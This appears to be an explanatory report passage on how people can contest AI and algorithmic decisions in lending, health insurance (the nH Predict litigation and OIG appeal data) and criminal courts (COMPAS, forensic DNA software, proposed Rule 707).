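The number in the second row doesn't help her find the mistake, which supports Górski's complaint about technical detail. But the first row, which reads most like a justification, is the only one that hides the error completely. Górski's own standard would rule it out, since he wants the facts of the case included. The most useful notice would list the specific entries that the lender has confirmed lowered the score, then explain why the lender considers them relevant.

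Górski suggests that a language model could write such justifications from the case file and the output of an explanation tool, but he recognises that it might invent facts. He proposes supporting the model with logical rules written by experts. A program could at least check that every debt mentioned in the justification appears in the borrower's file.

Complaints about wrong data are common enough to make this worthwhile. The CFPB received about 70,000 complaints about credit reporting in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026). Inaccurate information was the most common subject. These complaints are not proven errors, and some of the increase may reflect people complaining more readily.

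An applicant in the United States can get a free copy of the credit report behind a refusal if she asks within 60 days, and can dispute any error in it with the credit bureau. Goodwin reports that consumers often complained that bureaus took more than 30 days to reinvestigate. Even if the bureau deletes the entry, the lender does not have to reopen her application, so she usually has to apply again.

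## Challenging an AI output before a doctor, an insurer or a court

Patients whose insurers stop paying for a nursing home need someone to reconsider the decision, as do borrowers who are refused loans and defendants whose risk scores count against them in court.

### The steps of a challenge

A challenge usually has five steps, and it can fail at any of them. Each step depends on features that the developer and the institution have to build in beforehand.

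| Step | What the system and the institution need |
|---|---|
| Learn that AI was used | A record of every use, linked to the case file, and a duty to tell the person |
| Obtain the inputs and reasons | A stored copy of the inputs, the output and the cut-off applied |
| Show grounds for doubt | The original version of the model, and a way to rerun it with corrected data |
| Get a review | A reviewer with time, authority and evidence other than the score |
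| Get a correction | Power to change the decision and to fix the data at its source |

Suppose an insurer's software predicts that an 84-year-old woman with a broken hip needs 17 days in a nursing home, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If the insurer tells the family only that she no longer needs skilled care, her daughter has no reason to ask about software. But if the insurer has to disclose the prediction and its inputs, the daughter may notice that her mother is listed as living with family, when she actually lives alone, up two flights of stairs.

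To find out whether the mistake mattered, the insurer must rerun the software. If the vendor has since updated the model and the new version predicts 24 days, the difference could come from the correction or from the update. An insurer that kept the old version can confirm that the original record still gives 17 days, then correct only the living arrangements. With a language model, the insurer would also need to store the full prompt and any retrieved documents, and repeat each run several times because the answers vary.

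The reviewer should read the medical notes and record her own view before she sees the prediction, so that it does not sway her. She must also be able to disagree with the software without being penalised.

### Why an explanation may not show an error

An explanation describes how a model reached its output. To show that the output is wrong, a person usually has to compare it with something outside the explanation, such as the facts of her case.

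In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examined whether an absurd-looking explanation is enough to overturn a decision. They trained a model on German credit data, and it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks. According to the counterfactual explanation, it would have approved a loan of 1,382 marks. Asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower, so the model has clearly made a mistake. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case refusing the smaller one was right.

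A small example, adapted from the paper, shows how this can happen. A lender wants to approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model overestimates some people's chances:

| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

Anna can truthfully complain that the lender approved someone very similar to her. Treating them consistently, however, would mean refusing Ben as well.

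Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same in similar cases. Even if a person's intuition about lending is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Most models have such errors, so the conflict is weak evidence about the decision in her own case. The intuition may also be mistaken, since a very high income, for example, can come from unstable self-employment.

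### Evidence that should change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards.

**Wrong data.** If the loan applicant in the earlier example can prove she never missed a payment, her estimated risk falls below the lender's limit. This argument assumes the model is right about the corrected facts, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly object to that assumption. The researchers propose letting applicants see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

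People can challenge an AI output with evidence the model never considered. If software accuses a student of cheating, for example, the student might produce early drafts and a version history. Researchers have proved that using more evidence does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker weighs it perfectly. In practice, a lender has no formula for how much a letter from a new employer should count, so the lender and the applicant have to negotiate that.

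**Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least this chance of being wrong about her:

min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30, or 30%

This evidence is weaker than the other two kinds. The 30% applies before anyone knows which model the lender will pick, so it is not the chance that a particular refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right. The models could also all agree and be wrong because they learned from the same faulty records. A split among the models is a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but it does not prove that the lender should approve the loan.

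The proposals also assume that both sides want an accurate decision. This is plausible for a bank, which loses money by refusing good customers, but an insurer can save money by refusing care that a patient needs. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, assume that the two sides are opponents. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and consider a decision contestable if the person can get the first kind. By that standard, the strange result about the 1,382-mark loan might be enough to get the applicant a review, even though it does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

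The institution can still choose an unhelpful counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was rejected for service jobs after taking personality tests. He needed to know whether a better test score would have got him an interview. An employer could instead have told him that he would have got the job with a PhD, which might be true but useless to him. Even with the right counterfactual, he would have had to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant might not.

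Checking for discrimination can require testing many counterfactuals. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. With one alternative for each protected characteristic, there are 7 combinations to test for three characteristics (2³ − 1) and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The number is limited because unlimited questions might let someone copy the model or infer private information. Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model works may game it. For simple data errors, such as a wrong debt-to-income ratio in a mortgage application, the researchers prefer a cheaper solution, in which the bank shows the applicant her record and asks whether it is correct.

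Another of their examples is less convincing. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron. He could argue that the model's link between vegan diets and fatigue does not apply to him. However, thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so his risk may be high even if the model predicted it for a bad reason.

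Neither paper tested its proposals on people challenging real decisions, so it is unclear how many errors those people would find by asking a few questions.

### Contesting a diagnosis

In medicine, the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. They thought this required information about four things:

- the data the system used about the patient, including its source and quality;
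- the system's possible biases;
- how well it performed in tests;
- how the work was divided between the system and health professionals.

A patient can question an AI output without following the model's calculation. Suppose a hospital uses AI software to rate an 84-year-old's X-ray and tells her the X-ray shows pneumonia. She or her family could ask whether the developer tested the software on people over 80, how often it was wrong about them, and whether a radiologist examined the image before seeing the software's rating. If no radiologist did, she can ask for one to read it without the rating.

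The AI's test results alone cannot show that a patient's diagnosis is wrong, but a doctor can often collect new evidence, such as a blood test or another scan. The main weakness of Ploug and Holm's approach is that it relies on patients, who may be seriously ill and may not know what to ask. Their doctors could ask the same four questions for them.

### Lawsuits against US health insurers

The best-known dispute over AI and insurance concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The software compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH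 CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued the insurer in November 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reports their allegation that the insurer used software whose "rigid and unrealistic predictions" overrode doctors' judgments.

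UnitedHealth disputes this. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, quote naviHealth as saying that it does not use the tool to decide coverage, only to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, those staff were not free to disagree with the software, even if a person formally made each decision.

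The families' surviving claims are that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the families do not have to prove that any prediction was wrong. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required the company to hand over documents on how the software works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. The company does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the software, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to a claim about a broken promise.

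No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the families have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after they sued. That is too late to help a patient who needs care this week.

Humana faces a similar suit over the same software. Another suit alleges that Cigna's PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim per second. At that speed, a doctor's signature would not be evidence that the doctor had reviewed the claim.

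### How often patients appeal and win

Many news reports have repeated the Lokken complaint's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which is about two appeals for every 1,000 denials.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) has better figures. The office, which audits US health programmes, studied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Its data came from 19 companies that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The companies denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials,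 and 95% of those appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Denied | 120 |
| Denied and appealed | 22 |
| Reversed on appeal | 21 |
| Denied and never appealed | 98 |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95% success rate may not apply to the 98 denials that were not appealed. But if even a quarter of those denials were wrong, the people who were wrongly refused and never appealed would outnumber those who won an appeal.

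A reversal does not prove an error either, because insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to give way when one arrives, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes. Success rates also vary by type of care, with patients winning 43% of appeals over inpatient rehabilitation and 36% over long-term acute care hospitals. Connole reports in a trade newsletter that AHIP, the insurers' association, objects that the inspector general ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care.

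These figures are weak evidence about the software. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at companies that processed requests internally. Of the appeals against its denials, 97% succeeded. However, the figures cover requests for admission, while Lokken's family complains that a stay was cut short. Reversals were also common before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in 2019. According to the American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018), Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of their own denials that were appealed between 2014 and 2016.

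Insurers can evidently refuse a great deal of care without nH Predict. NaviHealth's highest denial rates were for services where it apparently does not use the tool. It denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. In the Lokken case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either service.

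### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score whose formula is secret. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

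Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company would not reveal how it weighted the factors. The court upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also ruled that courts may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing them must warn judges that:

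- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores are based on data about groups;
- no study had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need continual monitoring and updating.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the inputs is useful but not always enough. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole in 2016 and found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He could not show how much it had raised his score because the weights were secret. Rerunning the software with the correct answer would have shown the difference without revealing the formula. The warnings required in Wisconsin give a judge reason to be cautious but no way to determine whether a particular score is too high.

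### Access to forensic source code

Defendants have had more success in obtaining the code of forensic software, especially programs that analyse DNA from several people mixed together. These programs calculate a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed / probability if an unknown person did

A likelihood ratio of one million means the DNA data are a million times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if they did not. The ratio depends on assumptions about how DNA degrades and how often the test misses part of a profile, and a mistake in the code that applies these assumptions can change the strength of the evidence.

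Courts have disagreed about whether defendants can see a program's source code. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of the code for TrueAllele, a commercial program, because the code was a trade secret and the defence had not shown a need for it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the same program's code under a confidentiality order. At ten lines an hour, one person working full-time would need about eight and a half years to read the code's roughly 170,000 lines, so access helps only a defendant who can afford experts and knows where to look.

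Access to a program's code can reveal faults that a defendant would not otherwise find. In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert then found that the program left some data out of its calculations, a practice the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory stood by its results.

Testing a program on samples with known contributors is often more informative than reading its code, as developers argue, but the tests have to resemble the case. In a New York murder case in 2016, a program called STRmix linked the defendant, Oral Hillary, to a DNA sample, while another program, TrueAllele, found no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. Running a second program on the same data had exposed the uncertainty without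 anyone reading the code.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses in US federal courts to show that their methods are reliable. But a party might offer a program's output without an expert. In a crash case, for example, it could present a software estimate of a car's speed through a witness who only ran the program.

The proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence. The party offering it would have to show that the output helps the court decide the case, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

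The comment period closed in February 2026. As of late 2026, the rule still needed approval from the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it, so it could not take effect before December 1, 2027. Some critics fear that it would encourage parties to replace experts with software that the other side cannot question. The Department of Justice opposed publishing the proposal.

Rule 707 would also leave much of the problem unsolved. It concerns whether a court may admit the evidence, and does not itself give the opposing side the code or a chance to rerun the program. It would not bind state courts, which handle most criminal cases and have their own rules. Even in federal court, the rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing, so Rule 707 would not cover a score like the one in *Loomis*.

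### Faults that no single case reveals

Some faults show up only across many cases, so the people they harm can't see them. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to material submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). No patient could have seen that increase in her own letter. It coincided with the company's use of nH Predict, which doesn't prove that the software caused the denials or that they were wrong, but is a good reason to investigate. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

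Individual appeals can even hide such a pattern, because an insurer that quietly reverses the few denials people appeal has no need to change the process that produced them. But Huang and Grote point out that a model may treat groups similarly on average and still treat one person unfairly, so statistics cannot replace appeals.

Institutions can connect the two by recording why each appeal succeeded and searching for other cases with the same fault. If the woman with the broken hip wins because a form wrongly recorded her as living with family, the insurer can check everyone whose data came from that form. Leonelli's proposed design similarly logs each decision so that reviewers can spot recurring inconsistencies and revise the model.

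Appeals are still a biased sample of denials, because people who are very ill or have no family to help are less likely to appeal. An insurer or regulator could also have independent doctors review denials that nobody appealed. If they found that 40 of 200 randomly chosen denials were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% margin of error of 5.5 percentage points.

To choose such a sample, a regulator needs a record of every request. The inspector general recommended that the agency that runs Medicare collect this data regularly, including which contractor handled each request. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed with the report's other three recommendations, which were to fix the initial reviews that led to the high reversal rate and to find out why denial rates differ between companies and between groups of patients.
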